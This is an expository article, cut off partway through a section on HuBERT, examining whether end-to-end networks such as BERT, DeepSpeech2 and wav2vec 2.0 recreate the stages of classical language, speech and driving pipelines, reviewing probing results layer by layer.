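# Do end-to-end trained networks rebuild the processing stages they replaced?

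## Pipelines, end-to-end training and what rediscovery would mean

A pipeline is a chain of separately designed stages, each of which passes a defined output to the next. For decades engineers built software for language, speech, vision and driving this way. A text system, for instance, first labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on, then worked out the grammar of the sentence, and only then identified who did what. Researchers have since replaced many pipelines with single neural networks trained on examples of the input and the desired output. In the purest cases, nobody gives the network any labels for nouns, speech sounds or lanes. Some of these networks nevertheless contain information that resembles the output of the old stages. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that one language network holds this information in roughly the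 same order as the old stages. The significance of such a finding depends on what "rediscovers" means, because the word can cover both weak and strong claims.

### Four classical pipelines

In a classical text pipeline, a tagger marks "park" in the sentence "Ann will park her car" as a verb, although the same word is often a noun. A parser then identifies "Ann" as the subject and "her car" as the object. An entity recogniser marks "Ann" as the name of a person. Semantic role labelling records that Ann does the parking and that the car is the thing she parks, and coreference resolution links "her" to "Ann". *The Stanford CoreNLP Natural Language Processing Toolkit* (Manning, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2014) describes a widely used system of this type. Each component adds its analysis to a shared record of the text, and its code specifies which earlier analyses it needs and which it supplies,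 so a programmer can replace one component with another. CoreNLP runs entity recognition before parsing and has no semantic-role stage, so classical pipelines don't all have the same stages in the same order.

A conventional speech recogniser first computes acoustic features, which measure the energy in different frequency bands over short overlapping windows of sound, typically 25 milliseconds long with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds. An acoustic model uses these features to predict phones, the individual sounds of speech. A pronunciation lexicon then maps sequences of phones to words, such as n, ay, f to "knife". Finally, a language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words, which helps distinguish words that sound the same, such as "I" and "eye". Sainath, Prabhavalkar and colleagues (2017), in *No Need for a Lexicon?*, point out that engineers design the lexicon by hand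 and train the other components separately, on different data.

Older object detectors began with edges. The standard local descriptors, SIFT and HOG, are in essence histograms of edge directions within small blocks of the image, as *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) explains. On top of such descriptors sat models of parts and whole objects. The deformable part model has one coarse template for the object, the root filter, and a handful of finer templates for its parts. In the account by Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014), in *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, the score for an object at location s comes to

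score(s) = root(s) + Σₚ max over q of [ partₚ(q) − dₚ(s + vₚ − q) ]

Here vₚ is the usual position of part p relative to the root, q ranges over the part's possible positions, and dₚ is a quadratic penalty for displacement. A bicycle wheel slightly out of place still counts towards a bicycle, but the penalty lowers its score. Girshick and colleagues later showed that every step of this detector has an exact equivalent as a layer of a convolutional network. A network can therefore carry out the old procedure, at least in this case, but this doesn't show whether training leads it to do so.

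*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a driving pipeline with four stages. Perception detects objects and estimates their positions and speeds, prediction forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds, planning picks a safe and comfortable path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. Bounding boxes and trajectories pass from one stage to the next. Engineers can debug and replace each stage independently, but improving one stage may not improve the whole system. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a perception module may do well on detection metrics that have little to do with planning, and a prediction module may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use.

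### What end-to-end training removes

End-to-end training fits one network from raw input to final output, without the hand-designed intermediate outputs and separate training targets that each stage of a pipeline used to have. Nebot and Berrio Perez give the example of version 12 of Tesla's driving software, released in 2024, in which a single network replaced the whole chain from camera to actuator, including thousands of lines of hand-written rules.

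Sainath and colleagues measured the effect of one such removal. They trained the same type of speech network twice, once to output letters and once to output phones. The phone version needed a lexicon and a language model to produce words. With the stronger of two network designs, the letter version got 8.0% of words wrong on Google voice searches and the phone version 8.6%. On Indian English the gap was much larger, 18.4% against 31.6%. The phone version did better on proper names and rare words, where the hand-made lexicon and a language model trained on a billion words of text helped. The old stage therefore held some knowledge that the single network lacked, but overall accuracy was better without it.

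People use "end-to-end" loosely. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) lists eight things it can mean in speech alone, including a single joint model, joint training towards one objective, doing without a lexicon, and training from scratch. A system can meet some of these conditions and fail others. The absence of intermediate labels matters most for rediscovery, because a network trained on phone labels has not rediscovered phones if it turns out to contain them. Self-supervised models, which learn by predicting hidden or later parts of their own input, also do without such labels, though they are not trained for any one final task. One example is BERT, the Google language model that Tenney and colleagues studied. It was trained only to guess hidden words and judge whether one sentence follows another, in an English corpus of 3.3 billion words.

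### The cheque reader of 1998

A system can also keep its stages and train them together. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes one that reads the amount on a bank cheque. The first stage finds regions of the cheque that might contain the amount, and the next cuts each region into pieces of ink that might be characters. A convolutional network called LeNet-5 then scores each piece against 95 printable characters, plus a "rubbish" class for everything else. A grammar rules out strings that could not be an amount. The stages pass on scored alternatives instead of single answers. If a blob of ink could be one character or two, both possibilities go to the next stage, each with a penalty, and the final step picks the reading with the lowest total penalty.

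The usual practice at the time was to tune each module separately, assemble the system, and then adjust some of the parameters by hand. LeCun and colleagues considered this "almost certainly suboptimal" and made the stages differentiable, so that an error in the final amount gives a gradient, the direction and size of a correction, for the parameters of earlier stages. They set the parameters of the locator and the segmenter to reasonable values by hand, and trained the character recogniser on 500,000 character images and some further characters cut from cheques. They then trained the assembled system on whole cheques, without hand-made segmentation. In practice the corrections reached back only as far as the segmenter.

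On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the system read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%. Its predecessor read 68% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 31%. LeCun and colleagues attributed the gain to a bigger recogniser with more data, better use of the grammar and easier tuning. They considered joint training of minor importance here because it had adjusted only a small subset of the parameters. Joint training mattered more in their recogniser for pen computers, where it cut word errors from 4.6% to 3.2% with a dictionary of about 25,000 words.

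The cheque reader has a segmentation stage because engineers put one there, so that stage doesn't count as a rediscovery. LeNet-5, by contrast, learned its 60,000 adjustable parameters from pixels, and no engineer chose its features, so it makes sense to ask whether they resemble the hand-designed ones. The design still limits the answer, because each unit in the first layer receives input from only a small patch of the image, which forces the network to begin with local features of some kind.

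Some current driving systems are in the same intermediate position. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) uses the term "modular end-to-end" for systems such as UniAD, which keep perception, prediction and planning as parts of one network and optimise them towards a shared objective. Such a system maps nearby vehicles because it was designed to, so the map is weak evidence about what training produces on its own.

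### Layers, representations, probes and interventions

A network transforms its input in successive steps, called layers. Given "Ann will park her car", BERT starts with a vector (a list of numbers) for each word. The initial vector for "park" does not depend on the words around it. Each layer then computes a new vector for every word from the previous layer's vectors for all the words, so the vectors gradually incorporate context. The vector for "park" at a given layer is called the word's representation at that layer, and a layer's position in the sequence is called its depth. BERT has a 12-layer version and a 24-layer version.

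Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the layer-5 representation of "park" encodes that the word is a verb. She freezes the network's parameters, runs many human-tagged sentences through it, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict each word's part-of-speech tag from its layer-5 vector alone. If the probe does well on new sentences and beats a suitable baseline, the information is decodable. The baseline matters because a probe can score well even without context. Tenney and colleagues found that a probe could correctly predict 89% of part-of-speech tags at layer 0, so a score of 90% at a later layer shows very little.

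Tenney and colleagues also described two limits of the method. A probe may miss information that is present in a form it cannot detect, and finding information with a probe does not show how the network uses it.

An intervention tests directly whether a network uses a piece of information, by changing the network's internal activity and measuring the effect on its output. If the last word of the example is hidden, BERT has to fill the gap in "Ann will park her …" and should favour words such as "car". An experimenter can then alter the vector for "park" at a middle layer so that it no longer carries the verb tag, changing as little else as possible, and let the remaining layers run. If those layers rely on the tag, the guesses should shift as expected from the loss of a verb, and a random change of the same size should have much less effect. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic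 Constraint Violations?* (2026) uses interventions to study grammatical errors. It intervenes on features extracted with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits a representation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

### Five claims that "rediscovery" can cover

Each claim below attributes more of the old pipeline to a network than the one before it. A later claim does not always imply the earlier ones, since a network could use part-of-speech information without keeping it at any particular depth.

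1. *The information is decodable.* A probe on the frozen network should predict the old stage's output better than the same probe on context-free word vectors, or on a network that has had no training.
2. *It is concentrated at certain depths.* The probe's score should climb over a few layers instead of creeping up across all of them. Researchers often summarise this with the expected layer, roughly the depth at which adding layers improves the probe. Because that figure is an average, it can look precise even when the gains are spread through the whole network, so the spread needs reporting as well.
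3. *The depths follow the pipeline's order.* Tagging should come before parsing, and parsing before coreference, under more than one way of measuring depth. The researcher has to fix the expected order in advance: CoreNLP puts entities before parsing, whereas Tenney and colleagues list them after it. An order that holds in individual sentences is better support than one that appears only in averages.
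4. *The network uses the information.* This takes an intervention. Removing or altering the information should change the output in the expected way, and comparable changes to other information should not.
5. *The stages are separable modules.* Taking out the part of the network that does the tagging should spoil tagging, along with whatever depends on it, and leave the rest intact. Better still, one could swap in a replacement, as a CoreNLP user can. This is a lot to ask of a network that nobody designed to come apart.

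### Three views

The first view is that networks rebuild the stages. Its best-known statement for language is the 2019 paper by Tenney and colleagues, who wrote that BERT represents the steps of the pipeline "in an interpretable and localizable way". For vision, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) described image networks that learn a similar progression from data, from edges to small motifs to parts of objects to whole objects. The view is still current. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) calls it the emergent consensus that large language models reproduce a classic linguistic pipeline, with syntax before meaning, and reports partial confirmation. Tenney and colleagues claimed that the stages could be decoded from BERT, were somewhat concentrated and followed an order. They did not claim to have shown that BERT uses the stages, and they did not address whether the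 stages are separable.

Others hold that networks encode the information the old stages produced without rebuilding the stages themselves. de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, probed a Dutch version of BERT and a multilingual one. When they looked closely at part-of-speech tagging, they found the information spread over different parts of the network, which on this view means that BERT has no separate tagging stage. They suggested that combining layers may be more useful than picking the best one.

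The third view is that networks find methods of their own. Nebot and Berrio Perez come close to it when they write that joint training lets a driving network find intermediate representations suited to the whole task rather than to any one subtask. They say this holds "in principle", so it is a claim about what training allows, not a finding about what it produces. The 1998 cheque-reader paper makes an older, related argument that hand-designed features rest on the "probably incorrect" assumption that the designer can capture all the relevant information in the input. If that assumption is wrong, training can do better with other features. A probe for the old categories might still succeed on a network that uses other features, because those features are likely to correlate with the old categories.

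## The case from language: tagging, parsing and coreference across layers

BERT learned by filling in gaps in text. The training program picks 15% of the word pieces in a passage (common whole words or fragments of rarer ones), replaces most of them with a placeholder, and adjusts the network so that it gives the original pieces a higher probability. Many gaps are hard to fill well without grammar. In "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", the missing word should be "are" rather than "is" because "keys", four words earlier, is plural. This gives some reason to expect grammatical information inside BERT, though the training task doesn't determine its form or the layer where it appears.

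### Edge probing

Tenney and colleagues looked for this information with edge probing, a method they took from *What do you learn from context?* (2019). It puts the tasks of the old pipeline into a single format, in which a probe receives the network's vectors for one or two stretches of a sentence and predicts a label. Given the vectors for "eat" and "strawberry ice cream", for instance, it should predict that the second is the thing eaten. The probe has no access to the other words, so it can reliably predict a label that depends on the rest of the sentence only if the vectors already encode that context. Tenney and colleagues kept BERT frozen throughout.

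They used eight tasks. The first six correspond to stages or products of a classical pipeline, and the last two test finer points of meaning.

| Task | Example input | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "park" in "Ann will park her car" | verb |
| Constituents | "her car" | noun phrase |
| Dependencies | "Ann", "park" | subject |
| Entities | "Ann" | person |
| Semantic roles | "park", "her car" | thing parked |
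| Coreference | "Ann", "her" | same person |
| Semantic proto-roles | "park", "Ann" | acts on purpose |
| Relation classification | "storm", "flood" in "the storm caused a flood" | cause and effect |

An edge probe's task is easier than a parser's. Human annotators have already marked which words form a phrase, or which two words are related, so the probe only has to predict the phrase type or the relation.

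### Two measures of depth

Tenney and colleagues summarised the depth of each task in two ways. For the first, they gave the probe a weighted mixture of all the layers and let training set the weights. If hₗ(i) is the vector for word i at layer l, the probe receives

mix(i) = γ · Σₗ sₗ hₗ(i), where sₗ = exp(aₗ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ)

The probe's training fits the numbers aₗ and the overall scale γ separately for each task. The exponentials ensure that the weights sₗ are positive and add up to 1. The centre of gravity is the average layer under these weights:

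centre of gravity = Σₗ l · sₗ

A large weight suggests that a layer holds information useful for the task. It doesn't show how early a probe could have given the right answer, so the second measure addresses that. Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes, the first with access to layer 0 only, the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full network. They scored each by F1, which combines the share of a probe's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. The differential score of layer l is the gain from adding that layer, and the expected layer is the average depth of the gains:

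Δₗ = F1(layers 0 to l) − F1(layers 0 to l−1)

expected layer = Σₗ l · Δₗ / Σₗ Δₗ, with l running from 1 to the last layer

Here is how both come out for part-of-speech tagging in an invented four-layer network, with invented scores and weights.

| Layer | F1 with layers up to this one | Gain Δ | Mixing weight s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | – | 0.05 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 94 | 4 | 0.20 |
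| 3 | 95 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 95 | 0 | 0.25 |

The gains add up to 15, so the expected layer is (1×10 + 2×4 + 3×1 + 4×0) / 15 = 21/15 = 1.4. The centre of gravity is 0×0.05 + 1×0.10 + 2×0.20 + 3×0.40 + 4×0.25 = 2.7. Both figures are correct, though they differ by more than a layer. Most words become easy to tag after one layer, but the probe with access to all the layers gives the most weight to layer 3.

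Suppose another task in the same invented network gains exactly 3 points at every layer and has equal mixing weights. Its expected layer is (3 + 6 + 9 + 12) / 12 = 2.5 and its centre of gravity is 2.0. Both values fall in the middle of the network, although nothing in particular happens there. To catch such cases, Tenney and colleagues also measured how far the weights and gains were from an even spread, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the spread is even.

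### The order in the 24-layer BERT

In the larger BERT, the expected layers followed the textbook order: about 3.4 for parts of speech, 3.8 for constituents, 5.7 for dependencies, 6.5 for semantic roles and 9.5 for coreference. Entities came at about 4.6, between the two parsing tasks, whereas the paper's summary of the sequence places them after parsing (tagging, parsing, entities, roles, coreference).

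Tagging also came first of these six tasks by centre of gravity, at layer 11.7, and coreference came last, at 15.8. The other four all fell between layers 13 and 14, so the two ends of the order are better supported than the middle. The agreement between the measures is still some evidence for the order, because the mixing weights are parameters fitted on training data, while the gains are scores on separate evaluation data.

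The syntactic tasks were also easier to localise. Their mixing weights tended to concentrate in a few layers, while information for the semantic tasks was spread more widely. For relation classification and proto-roles, the weights were close to even across layers, and the probes kept improving through nearly the whole network. Tenney and colleagues left open whether BERT has trouble representing the right abstraction for these tasks or semantic information is harder to localise in any network.

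For many tasks the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, whereas the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since shallow statistics are enough to guess many cases and only the harder ones need more processing. Tagging is an extreme example, with 89% of tags already correct at layer 0 and about 97% correct with all the layers. Because the great majority of words need no context, the expected layer for tagging describes only where the probe gains the last eight or so percentage points.

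Tenney and colleagues acknowledged the general limits of probing and described the expected layer as only approximately the depth at which a probe gets an example right. Others have since challenged the order itself, arguing that some tasks involve words further apart than others, or that the averages hide other patterns. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, accounted for word positions, training rounds and random seeds, and doubted that layer depth is the best way to explain BERT. De Vries and colleagues did find the same broad order in Dutch and multilingual versions of BERT, though it was less neat.

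### "He smoked Toronto"

Even if the order holds on average, individual sentences can depart from it. Tenney and colleagues looked for departures in OntoNotes, a collection of texts with human labels for five of the eight tasks. Because the probes get most of these labels right from the earliest layers, the researchers searched for ambiguous sentences and followed the probes' answers layer by layer.

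One sentence begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", meaning that a player beat a team. The entity probe labelled "toronto" as a place when it had access to only the lowest layers. By layers 2 to 3, according to Tenney and colleagues' poster for the paper, the semantic-role probe had settled on "toronto" as the thing he smoked. Between layers 3 and 7, the entity probe switched from place to organisation, which is right for a sports team. In a strict pipeline that recognises entities before it assigns roles, the entity stage would have passed "place" to the later stages, and none of them could have sent back a correction.

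"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" calls the pipeline dynamic because a lower-level answer can change after a higher-level one has settled. The paper interprets this change as higher-level information helping to resolve an ambiguity. On this view, BERT has the stages of the old pipeline without its main weakness, the inability to undo an early mistake.

Their second example is less clear-cut. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the phrase "china today" is the name of a broadcaster. The probes first treated "today" as a common noun and a date. The part-of-speech label changed to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity label changed to organisation in layers 4 to 5. The role probe began to treat the phrase as the one doing the blacking out only in layers 6 to 9. BERT's reading of the phrase does change, as far as the probes can detect, but the changes follow the pipeline's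 usual order, from part of speech to entity to role.

The timing in the Toronto sentence is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the words "playoffs" and "hits" suggest a team even if the network hasn't worked out who smoked whom. The entity answer might therefore have changed without the role information. Testing this would require altering the role information inside the network and checking whether the entity answer still changes. And because Tenney and colleagues selected ambiguous sentences, the examples show that answers can arrive out of order, but not how often this happens in ordinary text.

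### Evidence from ELMo and from simpler probes

The idea that syntax comes before meaning in a language network is older than the BERT result. In 2018 Matthew Peters and colleagues examined ELMo, a model that learns by predicting the next word in each direction. ELMo has a context-free word layer, followed by recurrent layers that process a sentence one word at a time. They also examined convolutional and transformer versions. *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019) summarises their results as showing that information about word forms tended to be in the word layer, local syntax in the lower contextual layers, and longer-range meaning in the upper ones. If networks with such different designs all arrange information this way, the arrangement is unlikely to be specific to BERT.

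Jawahar and colleagues tested the 12-layer BERT on ten sentence-level classification tasks, which an earlier study had grouped as surface, syntactic or semantic. They trained a separate probe on each layer. They describe the results as a hierarchy, with surface features in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top.

The evidence for surface features is convincing. A probe for sentence length was most accurate at layer 3 (96.2%) and fell to 69.5% at layer 12, about 21 points below the same probe on an untrained BERT. Jawahar and colleagues suggest that training stores more complex information in the upper layers at the expense of simple facts like length.

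The line between syntax and semantics is less clear in their figures. The three syntactic tasks peaked at layers 6, 7 and 9, and the five semantic ones at layers 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12, which is later on the whole but overlaps a lot. Some of the peaks are also very slight. The probe for the tense of the main verb, for example, scored between 89.5% and 90.0% at every layer from 5 to 12. The task that peaked at layer 12 was to detect whether a noun or verb had been replaced with a random one. That fits the hierarchy well, since spotting an odd word requires a grasp of the rest of the sentence, but even at that layer the probe got only 65.2% right.

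They found phrase information in lower layers than this hierarchy might suggest. When they grouped the vectors for short phrases by similarity, the groups matched phrase types such as noun phrase and verb phrase best at layer 1, and about half as well by layer 7.

Another of their experiments tested whether harder grammar needs more depth. A probe had to predict whether a hidden verb was singular or plural, in sentences with up to four misleading nouns between the subject and the verb (like "cabinet" between "keys" and "are"). With no such nouns, a probe on layer 1 was right 91% of the time. With one, accuracy rose from 40% at layer 1 to 76% at layer 8. Jawahar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs its deeper layers for long-distance grammar, and the results with one misleading noun support this. With four, accuracy rose from 20% to a best of 49% at layer 9, which is no better than guessing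 between the two options.

Finally, Jawahar and colleagues asked which scheme for combining words best reproduces BERT's sentence vectors. They trained a simpler network to imitate the vectors using each word and its position, defined by left-to-right order, a syntax tree or another scheme. From layer 5 upwards, syntax trees gave the closest imitation. At layer 7, the average squared error was 0.0179 with syntax trees, 0.0201 with left-to-right order and 0.0237 with random trees. The researchers take this to mean that BERT implicitly combines words in a tree-like way. However, syntax trees beat left-to-right order by only around 5 to 15% in those layers, so they describe BERT's vectors better than the other schemes tested but not necessarily closely.

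### Parse trees as distances

Edge probing starts from phrases and word pairs that annotators have already marked. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) asked whether one can recover the whole parse tree from the word vectors.

In a dependency tree, each word except the root depends on another word. In "Ann will park her car", "Ann", "will" and "car" depend on "park", and "her" depends on "car". The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Ann" and "will" are adjacent in the sentence but two links apart in the tree, because the path runs through "park". "Park" and "car" are only one link apart, even though "her" comes between them in the sentence.

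Hewitt and Manning looked for a way to transform BERT's vectors so that geometric distance matches tree distance. Their probe is a single matrix B, which stretches, rotates and flattens the space. For words i and j with vectors hᵢ and hⱼ, the predicted distance is the squared length of the transformed difference:

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

They fitted B on sentences with human-made parse trees by minimising the average gap between predicted and true distances over all pairs of words. The same B has to work for every sentence.

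For a new sentence, the probe predicts a distance for each pair of words. An algorithm then builds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. If the predictions for the example are good, the algorithm links "Ann", "will" and "car" to "park", and "her" to "car". The links don't show which word is higher in the tree, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe of the same kind, in which the length of a word's transformed vector represents the word's distance from the root.

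The main test used sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English text. The table gives the share of links that the distance probe placed correctly.

| Representation | Correct links |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word layer, without context | 26.8% |
| Linking each word to its neighbour | 48.9% |
| Untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's word layer | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 77.0% |
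| 12-layer BERT, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| 24-layer BERT, layer 15 | 82.5% |

Even on the untrained baseline layer, which mixes in context at random, the probe gets nearly 60% of the links right, mostly through small departures from the left-to-right chain. BERT's training therefore accounts for about 23 percentage points of the final score. This large improvement probably isn't the probe's doing, because a single matrix has little room to learn parsing. Accuracy stopped improving once the transformed vectors had 64 to 128 dimensions, compared with 768 or 1,024 in the originals, so the tree occupies a fairly small part of the representation.

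Hewitt and Manning acknowledge that a deep network used as a probe would almost certainly parse better than theirs. They wanted to test the strict hypothesis that syntactic distance is a property of the whole vector space, and their results largely supported it for ELMo and BERT. However, the distance probe doesn't label the links it finds between words, so it can connect "Ann" to "park" without identifying Ann as the subject.

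The result does not fit neatly with any simple map of stages to layers. Trees were easiest to recover from layers 15 and 16 of the 24-layer BERT, while the expected layer for dependencies in the same model is about 5.7. The figures differ because the first method identifies the layer where the whole tree is clearest, and the second estimates the depth at which individual links stop being difficult to label. One could defend either answer as the "parsing layer".

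### Newer and larger models

All of these results concern models from 2018 and 2019. Li and Subramani (2025) made the broadest attempt to update them in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probing 25 models with up to 8 billion parameters, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. The paper's versions differ in their titles and claims, and only one argues directly for the pipeline.

The first version of Li and Subramani's paper, from June 2025, looked at two properties of words: the lemma, or dictionary form, which "walk" and "walked" share, and inflection, the grammatical form that "walked" and "jumped" share. Across six languages, linear probes usually predicted the lemma with 80 to 100% accuracy in early layers, but accuracy fell with depth. In DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, it fell from about 90% to 30%. The same kind of probe predicted inflection with 90 to 100% accuracy at almost every layer of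 almost every model, though accuracy was slightly lower for Turkish.

A later version, titled *Echoes of BERT*, addresses the 2019 question directly. It adds eight English tasks, from part-of-speech tagging to coreference, and uses the expected-layer and centre-of-gravity measures. Li and Subramani answer yes, reporting that in BERT and in newer models such as Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, early layers capture syntax, middle layers handle meaning and entities, and late layers encode links across the wider text. This is the strongest claim that the pipeline survives in newer models.

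The version that Li and Subramani published at the ACL conference in July 2026 returns to the two word properties, and its abstract no longer mentions the pipeline. Researchers can drop a result to sharpen a paper's focus, so the omission isn't a retraction. But anyone who cites the work for the claim that modern models rediscover the pipeline is relying on *Echoes of BERT*, not the conference abstract.

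The findings on inflection and lemmas support the pipeline view less than the title of the middle version suggests. A classical system works out inflection at one step, but in these networks a probe can find it in nearly every layer, including the earliest, so no particular depth stands out as the place where it is computed. The input word largely determines the lemma, and the lemma's decline with depth looks more like the gradual loss of information the network no longer needs than like the output of a stage. According to the 2026 abstract, in models that compress their middle layers into very few dimensions, steering (altering the internal vectors to change the result) also works less well in those layers, even though probes there remain accurate.

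*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) trains a probe for tree distance on six models and records where in each model it works best, counting several measuring points per layer in some of them. The best point was 16 of 26 in the 12-layer BERT and in GPT-2, and 9 of 13 in a newer version of DeBERTa. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, it came much earlier, at 8 of 29. Tree structure can therefore be decoded in models other than BERT, but the relative depth at which the probe works best differs considerably between models.

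*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) tests whether probes can detect structure described by Minimalist syntax, a theory of grammar that standard parsers don't use. In this theory, the mind builds a sentence in units called phases, and a finite clause such as "that she left" contains more phase structure than a bare one such as "her leave" in "I saw her leave". All 13 models tested, including members of the Gemma-3 family, showed the predicted effect, with finite clauses further from bare ones than infinitival clauses were. In the median model, the effect of finite clauses was positive at 94% of the layers with a statistically significant result, and the lowest figure for any model was 63%. These results support the view that networks rebuild linguistic structure, since the structure goes beyond what the old parsers produced. They fit less well with the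 idea of a parsing stage, because in most of these models the effect runs through nearly all the layers where the probes detect anything.

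## The case from speech: phones inside networks never taught them

Unlike BERT, which receives text already divided into words, a speech network receives a continuous signal, with no marks between phones and often no pauses between words. The letter-trained network of Sainath and colleagues turned this signal into text without a lexicon, but their comparison did not show whether the network also worked without phones or formed its own.

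English spelling gives one reason to expect phones inside these networks. To write "bought", a network must output a silent "g". The letters "ough" sound different in "though", "through" and "cough", and the vowel of "bought" is spelled differently in "law" and "taught". A network could learn every link between sound and spelling separately, but it would have less to learn if it first worked out which phones the speaker produced, whatever the voice, and then how English spells them in that word. Those two steps would correspond roughly to the acoustic model and the lexicon of the old recogniser. However, a large network trained on a thousand hours of speech may be able to learn all the links separately, so this argument only makes phones plausible.

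### Phones in DeepSpeech2

Belinkov and Glass (2017), in *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for phones in DeepSpeech2, a speech recogniser from Baidu. Its input is a spectrogram, which gives the strength of 161 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. Two convolutional layers and seven recurrent layers process the spectrogram, and a final layer assigns each frame (time step) a probability for each of 29 symbols: the 26 letters, a space, an apostrophe and a "blank". Belinkov and Glass used a version trained on LibriSpeech, about 1,000 hours of read English with ordinary transcripts.

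A transcript doesn't record when each letter occurs. DeepSpeech2 gets round this with a training loss called connectionist temporal classification, which adds up the probabilities of all the possible timings:

p(transcript | sound) = Σ over π of Πₜ pₜ(πₜ)

Here π is a sequence with one symbol per frame, and pₜ(πₜ) is the probability the network gives to the symbol πₜ at frame t. The sum covers every sequence that yields the transcript after merging repeated symbols and then deleting blanks. For the word "no" in three frames, with a dash for the blank, there are five such sequences: nno, noo, n–o, –no and no–. Training raises their total probability without using phones or requiring anyone to mark where each letter begins.

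Belinkov and Glass froze the network and ran it on TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences with the start and end of every phone marked. For each layer, they trained a small probe to predict the phone at each frame. There were 60 phone labels, and always guessing the most common one, "s", would be right 7.25% of the time.

Every layer and the raw spectrogram beat that figure by a good margin. Accuracy rose at the first convolution, fell sharply at the second, recovered to 33.67% at the fifth recurrent layer, and dropped again in the last two. Some of this pattern arises because each convolution halves the number of frames, so one frame can straddle two phones. When Belinkov and Glass ran the trained convolutions without skipping frames, the general pattern remained, but the later layers lost less accuracy. Giving the probe a window of neighbouring frames added 10 to 15 percentage points,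 so 33.67% understates how much phone information the network holds.

Belinkov and Glass also tested a lighter model with five recurrent layers of a different type. Its best recurrent layer reached 37.77%, although the model recognised speech less accurately, getting 15% of words wrong on LibriSpeech against 12% for the full model. Better recognition did not go with phones that were easier to read from the recurrent layers. They suggest that the full model's upper layers mainly represent sequences of letters, while its lower layers represent phones. In those lower layers, the full model scored slightly higher than the lighter one.

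These results show that a probe can decode phones from a network whose only training labels were letters. They are much weaker evidence that training put the phones there. The relevant baseline is the spectrogram rather than the 7.25% guess, and the probe predicted phones best from the lowest layers. When Belinkov and Glass grouped the phones into broad classes such as vowels, nasals and stops, the spectrogram beat the fifth recurrent layer on most of them. The clearest exception was affricates such as "ch", which begin like a "t" and end like a "sh" and so may require more context. The loss of phone information in the top layers is equally consistent with a pipeline whose later stages no longer need the phones and with a network that has no phone stage and gradually discards acoustic detail.

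### Networks trained on sound alone

Later work has focused on self-supervised speech models, especially wav2vec 2.0 (2020) and HuBERT (2021). Both divide a recording into 20-millisecond frames, hide some stretches, and learn to identify what belongs in the gaps. Wav2vec 2.0 distinguishes the right content from decoys taken from the same recording, while HuBERT predicts a category number for each hidden frame.

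Self-supervised models are trained without transcripts, so they provide evidence on a slightly different question from DeepSpeech2. They don't learn to spell, so phones cannot be an intermediate step towards spelling. If phones appear, it is presumably because they help the model predict a hidden sound from its neighbours. These models are therefore a good test of whether phone categories can emerge from sound, but a poorer test of whether a recogniser rebuilds the stages of older recognisers.

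Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, measured what each layer of wav2vec 2.0 represents without training any classifiers. They grouped each layer's vectors into clusters and calculated how much information a cluster gives about the phone or word. They also compared the vectors with acoustic features that engineers used to design by hand, and with word vectors learned from text. For this they used canonical correlation, which finds the weighted combinations of two sets of numbers that correlate best. The layers nearest the input correlated strongly with the acoustic features. Later layers represented phones, then the identity of words, then some of their meaning. After that the order reversed, and the last layers became more like the input again.

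The reversal makes sense for a network trained to identify sound, but it matches no stage of the old recogniser. The order is clearer in some versions than in others. In a 24-layer model trained on 60,000 hours of speech, phone information peaked at layer 11 and again at layers 18 and 19, while word identity was strongest from layers 12 to 18 and meaning from 14 to 16. In the 12-layer model, phone information peaked at layers 6 and 7, word identity followed a similar curve, and meaning peaked at layers 7 and 8. These peaks are so close together that it is hard to tell separate stages from a single one.

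Pasad and her co-authors then examined versions of the same models that had been trained further to output letters, which makes them more like DeepSpeech2. In these versions, the final layers no longer reverted towards the input. In the larger model, information about words rose throughout layers 19 to 24, while information about phones did not consistently rise. The further training therefore strengthened information about words more than information about phones.

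### How researchers score phone-like clusters

*HuBERT* is trained to predict labels that come from a clustering program. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) first sorted audio frames into 100 clusters using MFCCs, a standard set of hand-designed acoustic features, and trained a network to predict the cluster numbers of hidden frames. They then sorted the vectors from that network's sixth layer into 500 clusters and trained a new network to predict those cluster numbers.

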